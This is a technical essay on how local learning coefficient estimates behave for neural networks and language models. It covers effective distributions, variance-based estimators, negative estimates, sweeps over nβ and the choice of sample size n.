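A language model is almost never at a minimum of its population loss, yet its LLC estimates are often positive and repeatable. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* speculated that the estimator returns the LLC of a different loss, one that has a critical point at the checkpoint. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet, proposes a candidate for that loss.

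The construction starts from a table of the probabilities q(y|x), with a column for each sequence x of k tokens and a row for each continuation y of l tokens. Multiplying each column by √q(x) gives common sequences more weight. A singular value decomposition then expresses the weighted table as a sum of simple patterns, which Chen and Murfet call modes. Each mode links a weighted group of sequences to a weighted group of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

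If y always follows x and never follows anything else, the pair forms its own mode with strength √q(x). A pair that accounts for one sequence in 10,000 has strength 0.01. In the Pile, a large collection of text, one strong mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to", and another links various sequences to a closing bracket.

The next step is to discard all modes weaker than some cutoff, which in practice depends on nβ. The sum of the remaining modes can take negative values, so it may not be a probability distribution. Chen and Murfet therefore define the effective true distribution as the probability distribution closest to q in Kullback-Leibler divergence among those the retained modes can form. We write L_eff for its population loss.

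Their main theorem compares two LLC estimates at the same checkpoint, one with data from q and the other with data from the effective distribution. It makes two assumptions about the region that the sampler visits:

- The gradients of L and L_eff differ by less than A.
- The losses L and L_eff themselves differ by less than B.

Let M be a bound on the curvature of the loss and Q a bound on its slope. With a constant step size, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than about

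(nβ)² QA/(γ − nβM) + 2nβB

The proof compares two SGLD chains that have the same starting point and the same random noise, so the noise cancels in the difference between them. At each step, the mismatch A pushes the chains apart and the pull towards w* brings them back together. If the pull is strong enough, the distance stays bounded, and the proof uses Q and B to convert it into a difference in loss.

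This would explain why estimates can be stable at a checkpoint that is not near a minimum of L. Once a network has learned the strong modes, it has little gradient for learning the weak ones, so its checkpoint may be near a minimum of L_eff instead. The estimator is insensitive to the difference between the two losses.

### Testing the argument

The proof of the comparison between the two chains does not depend on how the second distribution came about, so it holds for any pair of distributions that meet the two assumptions and have the same q(x).

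However, the definition of the effective distribution requires the retained modes to form probabilities that add up to 1 after every sequence x, and in general they cannot. For example, two equally common sequences might have continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after the first and 0.3 and 0.7 after the second. The stronger mode alone multiplies one fixed pair of numbers by a different factor for each sequence, so the totals can't both be 1 and no closest proper distribution exists. Chen and Murfet mention a simpler construction that avoids the problem in this example, which sets the negative entries to zero and rescales each column. The theorem accepts any second distribution, so it still applies, but A and B then have to be small for the rescaled version.

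The arguments for small A and B are informal. For A, Chen and Murfet argue that a network with limited capacity cannot memorize every rare pair of sequences, and that networks learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. For B, they treat all modes as exclusive pairs of the kind described above and assume that long sequences are very improbable. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and one bit of entropy per token, the next-token argument holds only for sequences longer than 33 tokens. Their empirical work shows that modes in text look like recognizable patterns, but it doesn't measure A or B in a trained network or compare estimates under the two distributions.

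The theorem also requires nβM to be smaller than γ, so that the pull towards w* is stronger than the curvature in every direction. With the Pythia-6.9B settings, M must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cite a largest curvature of about 150 for a ResNet with 270,000 parameters. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit on M to 120.

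Meeting this condition distorts the estimate. When nβκ is below γ, a quadratic direction contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate, although it contributes 1/2 to the LLC. The theorem therefore applies where the localizing Gaussian strongly affects the result, and the estimate there is closer to a measure of average curvature than to a volume exponent.

The step from the theorem to checkpoints is even weaker. If w* is a minimum of L_eff, the gradient of L_eff is zero there, so the first assumption implies that the gradient of L at w* has norm below A. The argument can therefore explain stable estimates only at checkpoints where the true slope is already small. With M = 20 and Q = 10, the bound for the Pythia settings is 10A + 20B, so a gradient of norm 1 would make the bound at least 10. A simpler explanation may be enough, since with those settings the slope lowers the estimate by at most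 a third of the squared gradient norm.

Chen and Murfet say that they do not completely resolve the puzzle, and only that a minimum of L_eff is more reasonable than a minimum of L. Their proposal is best treated as a hypothesis about what the estimate measures. One could test it on synthetic sequences with known modes by removing the weak modes from the data and checking whether the estimate at a fixed checkpoint changes. For an existing model, if the checkpoint is assumed to be a minimum of L_eff, the gradient norm there on a large fresh sample gives a lower limit for A.

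### Estimating from the variance

The two-temperature formula and Imai's variance estimator both do without the reference loss, so neither Δ nor G can enter through it. In terms of nβ, the variance estimator is

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)]

where the variance is over the sampled parameters.

The slope can still affect the variance estimate through the sampled distribution. For a linear loss with slope g, Cai shows that the variance estimate is +(nβg)²/γ, the same size as the mean-based estimate but with the opposite sign. The variance estimate is therefore never negative at a steep checkpoint, but it is still incorrect. In a quadratic basin with a weak localizing Gaussian, the slope doesn't distort the estimate, because the sampler settles around the true minimum, where the variance is the usual one.

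Minibatches cause a second problem. If each sampled loss comes from a different minibatch, the variance includes the differences between minibatches, magnified by the factor (nβ)². Cai corrects for this by evaluating each sampled parameter on N fresh minibatches, estimating the minibatch noise from the spread of those N losses, and subtracting its expected contribution to leave the variance between parameters. Cai proves that the result is unbiased for the path the chain took, provided that the minibatches used for evaluation are not used to move the chain. The correction does not fix the error that arises when the chain samples from the wrong distribution.

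Cai first tested this on the losses u² and u²v², both with λ = 1/2, at nβ = 10,000 and with artificial noise of standard deviation 0.002. With N = 64, the noise adds 6.25 to the uncorrected variance estimate. The uncorrected estimates were 6.8 and 6.7, and the corrected ones were 0.58 and 0.43. The mean-based estimate was about 11 in both cases when its reference was the lowest noisy loss on the path. The lowest observed loss is a poor reference because a minimum over noisy values is almost always too low.

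The MNIST classifiers are a more realistic test. Cai trained five networks and ran five chains at each checkpoint. The averages at three checkpoints were:

| Epoch | Training loss | Mean-based estimate | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 40, minibatch noise accounts for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. From epoch 40 to 100, the uncorrected variance falls in all five networks, while the corrected variance rises. The rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization width, but it disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss fluctuations. Cai therefore presents the corrected variance as a diagnostic tied to a particular localization width, not as a learning coefficient.

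If the excess loss follows a power law around a true minimum, the mean-based and variance-based estimates both equal λ, so comparing them checks the power law. With the loss function and γ fixed, the mean-based estimate minus the variance-based estimate equals the rate at which the mean-based estimate changes with log(nβ). If the two agree, the mean-based estimate is locally insensitive to nβ.

Which estimate is larger helps identify why the two disagree. A slope in the loss, a reference loss that is too high or uncorrected minibatch noise makes the variance estimate larger than the mean-based one. A strong localizing Gaussian or a reference loss that is too low has the opposite effect. By this reading, the slope dominates at epoch 1 in the MNIST networks. At epoch 100 the mean-based estimate is over 60% above the corrected variance estimate, so neither estimate should be reported as the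 LLC.

The mean and variance estimates can agree and still be wrong. For u²v² with Cai's settings, their exact targets are 0.430 and 0.425, but λ is 0.5. On Watanabe's curve that bends around the truth, both estimates tend to 1/2 although λ is 1/4.

The variance is also harder to measure. With λ = 100 and 1,000 independent samples, the relative error is about 0.3% for the mean-based estimate and 4.5% for the variance-based estimate. For large networks, the variance-based estimate works better as a check on the mean-based one than as a replacement for it.

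### Reading negative estimates

A negative estimate means that the sampled parameters had a lower average loss than the checkpoint. It can't be read as a small LLC, because a learning coefficient cannot be negative. Dividing the estimate by nβ gives the difference in loss. For example, an estimate of −50 at nβ = 300 means that the average loss of the samples was about 0.17 nats below the checkpoint's. The lowest loss nearby is at least that far below the checkpoint's, provided that the difference isn't noise from comparing different minibatches.

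Positive estimates can contain the same error. If the LLC is 100 and the slope lowers the estimate by 60, the result is 40, which looks plausible. In Cai's networks, the average mean-based estimate was negative up to epoch 8 and then rose steadily to 373. Much of the early rise must come from the slope shrinking as training progressed. Someone who plotted only the positive values could mistake that rise for growing complexity.

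One can first look for the cause in the loss along the chain. A steady fall from the first step suggests that the checkpoint is on a slope, while a sudden drop after a long flat stretch suggests that the chain has escaped into another basin. Running gradient descent without noise from the checkpoint, with the same γ, gives a rough measure of Δ, and nβΔ then shows whether the slope is large enough to explain the result. Comparing separate subsets of data then helps tell incomplete training from sampling noise.

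For a checkpoint on a slope, the cleanest remedy is to continue training at a low learning rate until the loss levels off, and to estimate there. The estimate then describes the new parameter, which may differ from the checkpoint in the property being studied. When the checkpoint itself matters, lowering nβ or raising γ reduces the slope's effect on the estimate, but also makes the estimate less sensitive to fine structure. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, and reducing the step size while lengthening the chain. Smaller steps and a longer chain help if the sampler is unstable, but on a real slope the longer chain gives the sampler more time to move downhill.

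Negative estimates should stay in the reported results. Setting them to zero or deleting them raises the average and hides the checkpoints where the theory applies least. If chains have to be excluded because they diverged, the report should include how many there were and the exclusion rule.

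## What changing nβ does to the estimate

Lowering nβ makes an LLC estimate less sensitive to sampling noise and to a slope at the checkpoint. It also changes what the estimate measures, because nβ determines how far above the minimum the sampler goes.

### The height at which the sampler works

The estimate λ̂ is nβ times the average excess loss of the samples over w*, so that average excess is λ̂/(nβ). With an estimate of 100 at nβ = 300, the samples' loss is on average about 0.33 nats higher than the loss at w*. With the same estimate at nβ = 72,400, it is only 0.0014 nats higher.

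The landscape can have different volume exponents at these two heights. Let V(k) be the volume of nearby parameters with excess loss below k, and let Λ(k) = kV′(k)/V(k), which is the slope of log V plotted against log k. If V is a pure power of k, Λ(k) equals λ at every height. Otherwise it approaches λ only as k goes to zero. For a perfect sampler and a flat prior, integration by parts gives

λ̂ = ∫ Λ(k) V(k) e^(−nβk) dk / ∫ V(k) e^(−nβk) dk

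The estimate is a weighted average of the exponents Λ(k) at different heights k, and the weight is largest where k = Λ(k)/(nβ). When λ is 100, the spread of the weight is about 10% of its mean height, so the estimate reflects a narrow range of heights. When λ is 1/4, the spread is nearly as large as the mean.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, similarly treat the radius of the ball around w* as the scale over which the estimate averages out small fluctuations in the loss.

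### A loss with two exponents

For a single parameter with L(w) = δw² + w⁴ and δ = 0.01, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The exponent is close to 1/4 further out, where the fourth power dominates, and close to 1/2, the true learning coefficient, nearer zero, where the quadratic term dominates. The exponent changes between these values around nβ = 1/δ² = 10,000.

Integration by parts gives the estimate as 1/4 + ½ · nβ · δ · E[w²], and numerical integration supplies the average:

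| nβ | Average excess loss | Share from the quadratic term | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.013 | 6% | 0.257 |
| 300 | 0.0009 | 20% | 0.277 |
| 10⁴ | 0.00004 | 64% | 0.367 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0000005 | 99% | 0.493 |
| 10⁸ | 0.000000005 | over 99.9% | 0.4999 |

Both 0.257 and 0.4999 are correct. Someone who wants to know how much room there is for parameters within 0.01 of the minimum needs 0.257, and would be misled by 0.4999. But it would be wrong to report 0.257 as the learning coefficient in the limit.

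The estimate rises slowly during the transition, from 0.275 at an nβ of about 250 to 0.475 at about 230,000. It can therefore look almost flat over a tenfold range of nβ, even in the middle of the transition.

Curvature alone does not fully explain the estimate. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* points out that the rank of the Hessian cannot distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power from one in which it does not rise at all. In the example with δ = 0, the Hessian is zero, but the estimate is still 1/4.

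In a language model, a small δ might come from a pattern that occurs in few contexts. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* describes the inverse temperature as a control on resolution for a similar reason, since rarer patterns start to matter as β rises.

The samples' average excess loss is λ̂/(nβ), so large networks need a large nβ to get close to the minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives λ = K(3p − 1)/2, under some genericity assumptions, for a network of hidden width K that has learned addition modulo a prime p. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is 80,896. The experiments use nβ = 30, so an estimate equal to this prediction would require an average excess loss of about 2,700. A network that always outputs zero has a much lower loss, about 0.5 per example or 550 summed over the roughly 1,120 training examples. Keeping the average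 excess loss to 0.01 would take an nβ of about eight million. The paper sensibly interprets its estimates only up to an unknown scale, and finds that they grow linearly with p and K.

### Why practitioners left β = 1/log n

Researchers made the change because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. Two calculations show why smaller values of nβ help.

Raising nβ lowers the largest stable step size for SGLD, so the chain must run longer. SGLD becomes unstable if η(nβκ + γ) exceeds 4, where η is the step size and κ is the curvature in the steepest direction. A direction in which only the localizing Gaussian acts needs about 1/(ηγ) steps to settle. The chain must therefore run for at least (nβκ + γ)/(4γ) steps. With γ = 1 and κ = 150, that is about 2.7 million steps at nβ = 72,400 and about 11,000 at nβ = 300.

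The second concerns minibatches. Suppose the slope of the loss along one direction has variance σ² between samples. With batches of b samples, the gradient noise adds to the noise that SGLD injects on purpose, and the ratio of their variances is

η(nβ)²σ²/(4b)

The direction's contribution to the estimate is too large by about this fraction. In a realizable regular problem, σ² equals κ at the optimum. With b = 32 and ηnβκ = 0.1, which is comfortably stable, the fraction is 0.23 at nβ = 300 and 57 at nβ = 72,400. The deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues used for validation would barely show this problem, because their data had no output noise, so σ² is zero at the minimum.

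### What Watanabe's theorem covers

The usual justification for other temperatures is the main theorem of Watanabe's 2012 paper. Chen and Murfet cite it for the claim that the estimator remains valid at β = β0/log n when β0 is not 1. That claim is correct, but it does not justify keeping nβ fixed as n changes.

In the theorem, β0 is a constant, so nβ = β0n/log n grows without limit as n increases. Holding nβ at 300 requires β0 to shrink, to about 0.004 for a million samples and 0.000006 for a billion.

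The proof also fails at its first step, where Watanabe discards all parameters with an excess loss above 1/n^r, for any r below 1/2, because the tempered posterior gives them negligible weight. For a million samples, this cutoff can be as low as about 0.001. At nβ = 10, a parameter with an excess loss of 0.001 loses only 1% of its weight, so discarding it is not justified.

Estimating λ does not require the exact form β = β0/log n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theorem to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) in place of the loss. It notes that this form is used for the comparison with the free energy. For estimating λ alone, nβ can grow more slowly. The random part of the estimate shrinks as β goes to zero, and the error from the finite height shrinks as nβ goes to infinity. For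 example, nβ = √n/log n would meet both requirements.

When nβ is fixed, the estimate converges to the exponent at one height as the dataset grows. In the example above, the estimate at nβ = 300 tends to 0.277. This convergence requires only that the empirical loss approach the population loss uniformly over the region the sampler visits, so it holds even when relatively finite variance fails. That is an advantage of fixing nβ, but the limit equals λ only if the exponent has already stopped changing at that height.

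### Learning capacity

A related quantity makes the dependence on sample size part of its definition. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treat the number of samples N as an inverse temperature and define a learning capacity by analogy with heat capacity:

C(N) = −N² dU/dN

where U(N) is the rate at which the free energy rises with N, or roughly the expected loss on the next sample. If U(N) = L(w0) + λ/N, then C(N) = λ. For a regular model the capacity is half the number of parameters when N is large, and for a singular model it is Watanabe's learning coefficient.

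If the loss function stays the same as N changes, the capacity C(N) is N² times the variance of the loss over the posterior. This is Imai's variance estimator with N in place of nβ, so for the loss δw² + w⁴ the capacity also rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as N increases.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured this quantity in trained networks. For each of about 15 sample sizes, they resampled four datasets, split each into five cross-validation folds, and trained networks with five random seeds for each fold, giving 100 networks per sample size. They used the average held-out loss as U(N) and calculated the capacity from the derivative of U(N). They found that the capacity is nearly constant at small N, rises steeply at intermediate N and levels off again at large N.

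| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| ALL-CNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 |

The capacity is below 2% of the number of weights in every case. Chen and colleagues also found that architectures with very different numbers of weights had the same capacity when N was small. They advise collecting more data in that situation, and looking for a better architecture once the capacity has levelled off at large N.

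The rise with N is more convincing than the two flat ends. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari fitted a sigmoid in log N to avoid differentiating noisy losses, and a sigmoid levels off at both ends by construction. A polynomial fit gave similar results, but they constrained the polynomial to rise as well.

Measuring the capacity also involves changing N and retraining, which moves the parameter, whereas a sweep over nβ for an LLC estimate stays at one checkpoint. The held-out losses come from individual trained networks, not from predictions averaged over a posterior. In a regular model, the capacity computed from these losses is the singular fluctuation ν, which equals λ only if the model is realizable.

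### How to sweep nβ

The height dependence makes a single estimate hard to interpret, but it is easy to measure. A workable procedure is:

1. Choose about three values of nβ per factor of ten, over three orders of magnitude if the data allow it. The upper end should stay below the noise thresholds for n. With a million samples and no evidence for the variance condition, that means stopping at a few hundred.
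2. Retune the step size at every value. Making η proportional to 1/(nβ) is a good start. Increase the batch size as nβ rises, or the gradient noise will push the estimates up.
3. Lengthen the chain at each value until doubling it no longer changes the estimate.
4. Repeat the sweep with a much smaller γ.
5. Plot the estimates against log(nβ), and give the average excess loss at each point.

Samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter can reduce the work in the second step. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that two of these, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, recovered the known coefficients of deep linear networks better than the other samplers they tested.

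A plateau is a range of nβ, spanning at least a factor of ten, over which the estimates differ by no more than the variation between chains. The estimate there can be used as the exponent for the corresponding range of heights. If there is no plateau, one should report the curve of estimates against nβ, because any single estimate would depend on an arbitrary choice of nβ.

The gap between the mean-based and variance-based estimates gives the local slope of the curve without a sweep over nβ. In the example at nβ = 10,000, the two estimates are 0.367 and 0.328. The difference means that, at that point, the curve is rising at a rate of 0.039 for each factor of e increase in nβ, or about 0.09 for each factor of ten.

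Multiplicity above 1 also prevents a clean plateau. For u²v² with a localizing Gaussian of width 2, λ is 0.5, but the exact targets at nβ = 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are 0.396, 0.416, 0.430 and 0.439. Because the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/log(nβ), one can regress the estimates on 1/log(nβ) and take the intercept, which here is 0.466, closer to λ than any of the four values. But this method assumes that the logarithm causes the drift. For δw² + w⁴, where the drift comes from the change between the quadratic and quartic terms, the same regression at nβ = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 gives 0.355, which is neither the exponent for w² (1/2) nor the one for w⁴ (1/4).

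Few sweeps of nβ have been published. Murfet and colleagues fitted only five temperatures, and their nearly straight lines suggest a constant exponent over that range. Chen and Murfet noted in 2025 that, for transformers, researchers had varied β mainly to choose sampler settings and had not studied its effect on the estimates in much detail.

### False plateaus

A chain that is too short can produce a flat curve at the wrong value. Cai's toy experiments set the step size η to 0.05/(nβ), which is a reasonable rule. But applying it to δw² + w⁴ and averaging over only 100 steps from w = 0 gives an estimate of about 0.024 at every nβ above 100,000, where the correct values run from 0.45 to 0.5. The curve is flat because the chain's progress in a quadratic direction depends on the product of η and nβ, which the rule holds constant. Doubling the chain length nearly doubles the estimate, which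 shows that the chain was too short.

Some published chains are short by this standard. The grokking experiments above use a step size of 0.0001, γ = 5 and 700 steps per chain, but a chain with these settings would need about 2,000 steps to settle in a direction where only the localizing Gaussian acts. Hennick and De Baerdemacker use a step size of 0.00001, γ = 100 and 400 steps with no burn-in, where about 1,000 steps would be needed. Estimates from such chains depend on the average curvature near w* and on how far the chain has moved.

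The localizing Gaussian can also create a flat curve. If the loss has curvature 1 in ten directions and 10⁻⁸ in a thousand others, λ is 505. With γ = 1, the estimate stays between 4.9 and 5.1 from nβ = 100 to nβ = 10,000, because the Gaussian holds the sampler too close to w* for the thousand shallow directions to matter. Halving γ would hardly change the estimate, but reducing it by a factor of 100 raises the estimate at nβ = 10,000 from 5 to 10, which is why the fourth step of the procedure uses a much smaller γ.

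Increasing γ in proportion to nβ is worse. With γ = nβ/10, the estimate for δw² + w⁴ levels off at 0.083. The added Gaussian acts as a permanent part of the loss, so raising nβ cannot reduce its influence.

If a network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the estimate has no plateau as nβ increases at fixed γ. The estimate is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above γ/(nβ), so each tenfold increase in nβ adds about the same amount to it. *Learning Capacity* discusses a similar effective dimension from PAC-Bayes theory, which counts the Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that falls as 1/N.

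### Comparing checkpoints and models

Two models' estimates can only be compared meaningfully at the same nβ, because their curves against nβ can cross. The loss u⁶ + v⁶ gives an estimate of 1/3 at every nβ. This is higher than the estimate for δw² + w⁴ at nβ = 300, which is 0.277, but lower than the one at nβ = 1,000,000, which is 0.493. Each ranking is correct at its own nβ. If the ranking of two models matters, it should be checked at several values of nβ.

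The loss must also have the same normalization, because dividing it by a constant c has the same effect on the sampler and the estimate as dividing nβ by c. In its experiments on strings of brackets, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) sums the loss over closing brackets but divides by the number of all predicted positions, and notes that the frequency of closing brackets therefore affects the scale. If closing brackets filled half the positions in one dataset and a quarter in another, the same nominal nβ would put twice as much weight on the mean loss per closing bracket in the first dataset.

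Matching nβ and the loss is still not enough if the chains have not converged. The same paper uses nβ = 1.77 throughout but different sampler settings for different parts of the network:

| Part sampled | Step size | Total steps | Step size × steps | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 0.000025 | 160 | 0.0040 | 0.012 |
| One MLP | 0.000015 | 160 | 0.0024 | 0.025 |
| One layer | 0.00001 | 180 | 0.0018 | 0.050 |
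| Full model | 0.000005 | 210 | 0.00105 | 0.100 |

A direction in which the chain is far from equilibrium contributes to the estimate in proportion to the step size times the number of steps. In such a direction, the same curvature contributes almost four times as much to a head's estimate as to the full model's. With these settings, the chain for a head has time to reach equilibrium only in directions with a curvature above roughly 140. This mismatch affects comparisons between a head and a layer, but not comparisons of one head across checkpoints.

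The data must also be the same, because the LLC is defined for a particular population loss, and different data define a different loss. For two checkpoints from one training run, both estimates should be computed on the same samples, ideally in the same minibatch order, so that sampling noise affects them similarly and partly cancels in the difference.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* compares checkpoints within single runs and divides training into stages at the points where the estimate turns. For its three-million-parameter language model, the estimate changed by +26.4, +22.5, −1.57, +8.62 and +1.77 over five successive stages. Large rises like the first two are unlikely to depend on the exact nβ. The drop of 1.57 is small enough that a different nβ could plausibly remove it and the boundaries of that stage, so a short sweep of nβ is worth running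 at the checkpoints on either side.

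## Choosing n for a language model trained on each token once

A language model usually goes through its training text once, so its checkpoints do not minimize any particular empirical loss. If the corpus is well shuffled, each minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. The formula for the LLC estimate still contains an n, which the training run does not determine. Since n affects the sampling only through the product nβ, choosing n means choosing which posterior to sample.

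### One training run, four values of nβ

Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 3,355,016 parameters on part of the Pile. Training took 50,000 steps, each on a minibatch of 100 contexts of 1,024 tokens. The network therefore saw five million contexts, or 5.12 billion tokens. The rule β = 1/log n gives very different values of nβ depending on what counts as a sample:

| What n counts | n | nβ = n/log n | Average excess loss if the estimate is 100 |
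|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.12 billion | 229 million | 0.0000004 |
| Training contexts | 5 million | 324,000 | 0.0003 |
| Contexts in a held-out set of 100,000 | 100,000 | 8,690 | 0.012 |
| Contexts in a minibatch | 100 | 21.7 | 4.6 |

The last column is 100 divided by nβ, in nats per token. If n is the token count, the sampler would explore parameters whose losses differ by less than a millionth of a nat. If n is the minibatch count, an estimate of 100 would mean the sampled networks had an average loss 4.6 nats per token higher than the trained network's.

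Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log 100 for this run but do not state which n they multiplied it by. That n was almost certainly 100, the minibatch size. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which has three of the same authors, uses the same kind of network with the same step size, γ, number of chains and chain length. It lists nβ as 21.7, which is 100/log 100.

The step size also suggests that n was 100. With a step size of 0.001 and γ = 100, SGLD is stable only if the steepest curvature is below about 3,900/(nβ). For n = 100, nβ is 21.7 and the limit is 180. For n = five million, nβ would have been about 1.1 million and the limit 0.0036, so the chains would almost certainly have diverged, but the estimates varied little across ten training runs.

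### The case for each candidate

Setting n to the total number of training tokens has the clearest Bayesian meaning, because someone who updates on the corpus once multiplies in each token's likelihood once, and single-pass training also uses each token once. But sampling at nβ = 229 million is impractical. If the steepest curvature is 10 and γ is 100, a chain needs at least 5.7 million steps to settle in the flattest directions, more than a hundred times as many as the training run took.

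A second problem is noise in the data used for the estimate. A held-out set of 100,000 contexts contains about 102 million predicted tokens, so setting nβ to 229 million would count each token more than twice. Even if the model were regular, correctly specified and at its population optimum, and the tokens were independent, the estimate would average about −1.2 times λ.

Whole contexts fit the theory better than tokens do, because the theory requires independent data points and shuffling makes contexts nearly independent. The two counts are easy to mix up. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, for example, treats the data as n independent tokens in its main derivation, but describes this assumption as a severe weakness for language in its appendix, where it proposes treating each full context as one data point. The objection to counting contexts is that most software averages the loss over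 token positions, so the number of contexts, five million, is the wrong multiplier for that average.

The n in L_n is the size of the dataset used for the estimate, so using that size for n everywhere would match Watanabe's theorem. It also indicates how much sampling noise to expect. But a researcher can make this dataset as large as they like, and a larger one shouldn't change what the estimate measures. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tested this on a transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its context. With nβ fixed, the estimates quickly levelled off as the dataset grew.

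This n may not exist. A chain of 200 steps with 100 contexts per step uses only 20,000 contexts. If the sampler draws fresh text at every step, there is no fixed empirical loss, and sampling noise appears only in the gradients and the recorded losses.

The minibatch size is the least natural choice of n in theory, but it works in practice. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* sets nβ = m/log m, where m is the minibatch size, because a larger nβ requires small steps, large batches and long chains.

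Another argument for that rule is that it keeps the effect of minibatch noise on the estimate roughly constant across batch sizes, if the step size is proportional to 1/(nβ). The effect is then proportional to nβ/m, which equals 1/log m under the rule. This ratio is 0.22 for a batch of 100 and 0.14 for a batch of 1,024.

The drawback is that the batch size m describes the sampler and its hardware. Doubling it from 100 to 200 raises nβ from 21.7 to 37.7 and so changes the posterior, even though the network and the data stay the same. The paper found that batch size itself made a negligible difference over the range it tried. Watanabe's derivation of 1/log n also gives no reason to use a minibatch size in the logarithm.

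The remaining option is to set nβ directly, without choosing n. This describes most accurately what the sampler does, and it keeps the posterior the same when the batch or dataset changes. However, the theory then doesn't determine a value for nβ, and researchers tend to copy one from an earlier paper that may have used a different model, context length or loss.

Estimates on data other than the training data are another reason to choose this option. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated LLCs for single attention heads and for particular kinds of data, such as computer code. In one case, they used a smaller one-layer transformer to define the data distribution. The network under study had never trained on that distribution, so a count of training samples would be zero. The LLC is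 still well defined, provided that the trained parameter is a local minimum of the loss on that distribution.

### Why n should not grow with training

Another candidate for n is the amount of data the model has seen by each checkpoint. This choice would seem natural by analogy with Bayesian learning, where the posterior can move to a region of parameter space with lower loss but higher LLC as n grows. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* uses this analogy to interpret changes in the LLC estimate during training.

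But then nβ would change from one checkpoint to the next, and the estimates would no longer be comparable. In the run above, the network had seen 90,000 contexts by step 900 and five million by the end. If nβ were set to n/log n, it would rise from 7,890 to 324,000, a factor of 41.

Suppose the network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with 100 directions for each factor of ten. At fixed γ, the estimate would rise by about 50 for each tenfold increase in nβ. Between step 900 and the end of training, it would rise by about 81 even if the weights never changed, so a plot of the estimates would seem to show the network becoming more complex.

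The estimate can also be too low. If a checkpoint's loss is 0.001 nats above the loss at a point the sampler can reach, the shortfall is 7.9 at the first value of nβ and 324 at the last. With both effects present, nobody could tell from the plot how much the network had changed.

For Bayesian model selection, it is better to estimate the LLC at one nβ for all checkpoints and use the growing n only in the free energy, nL + λ log n. The LLC matters little in this formula at the size of a real corpus. When n is 5.12 billion tokens, an LLC lower by 58 offsets a loss higher by only 0.00000025 nats per token, and differences in loss between checkpoints are usually far larger. This calculation assumes that the estimate at the chosen nβ is close to λ.

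### Tokens, contexts and the scale of the loss

A context of K tokens gives the model K − 1 predictions to make. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* and Wang and colleagues define the loss as the average over these positions and over n contexts. The negative log likelihood of a whole context is the sum over positions, so

L_sum = (K − 1) · L_mean

The sampler and the estimator both multiply the loss by nβ. To keep the same posterior and the same estimate when changing the loss, one must therefore use

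(nβ for L_mean) = (K − 1) · (nβ for L_sum)

With contexts of 1,024 tokens, nβ = 21.7 on the averaged loss is equivalent to nβ = 0.021 on the summed loss. Someone who took nβ = 30 from a study that averages the loss and used it in code that sums the loss over contexts of 2,048 tokens would be sampling at the equivalent of nβ = 61,410 on the averaged loss.

This conversion removes most of the disagreement between using tokens and using contexts as the samples. With five million contexts and the summed loss, the standard rule gives nβ = 324,000, which is equivalent to 332 million on the averaged loss. Using tokens as the samples gives 229 million. The remaining factor of 1.45 comes from the logarithm in the rule. The large gap in the earlier table appears only when n counts contexts but the loss is averaged over positions, which gives a whole context the weight of a single token.

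That weight is right if each context supplies only one prediction. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* describes such a loss, which scores only the prediction at one randomly drawn position in each context. The population loss is the same, and the scored predictions are independent because they come from different contexts. In the regression transformer, both losses ranked the checkpoints in the same order. The estimates were also close, except at the last checkpoint, where the usual loss gave a higher value. This is reassuring about overlapping contexts, but for a language model, scoring one position per context would discard over 99.9% of the predictions.

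The choice of nβ also depends on the loss's units and noise model. A loss in bits is 1.44 times the loss in nats, so nβ must be smaller by a factor of 1.44. The regression transformer used the squared error, and its outputs had noise of variance 0.125. The negative log likelihood with that variance is four times the squared error, plus a constant, so the paper's nβ of 66.7 corresponds to 16.7 on the likelihood scale.

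### The same question in BIC

Statisticians have long debated a similar question about what to count as n in the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty of (d/2) log n was derived for independent observations. If a study measures 100 patients ten times each, n could be 100 or 1,000. The nlme package for R counts measurements, while the MIXED procedure in SAS normally counts subjects.

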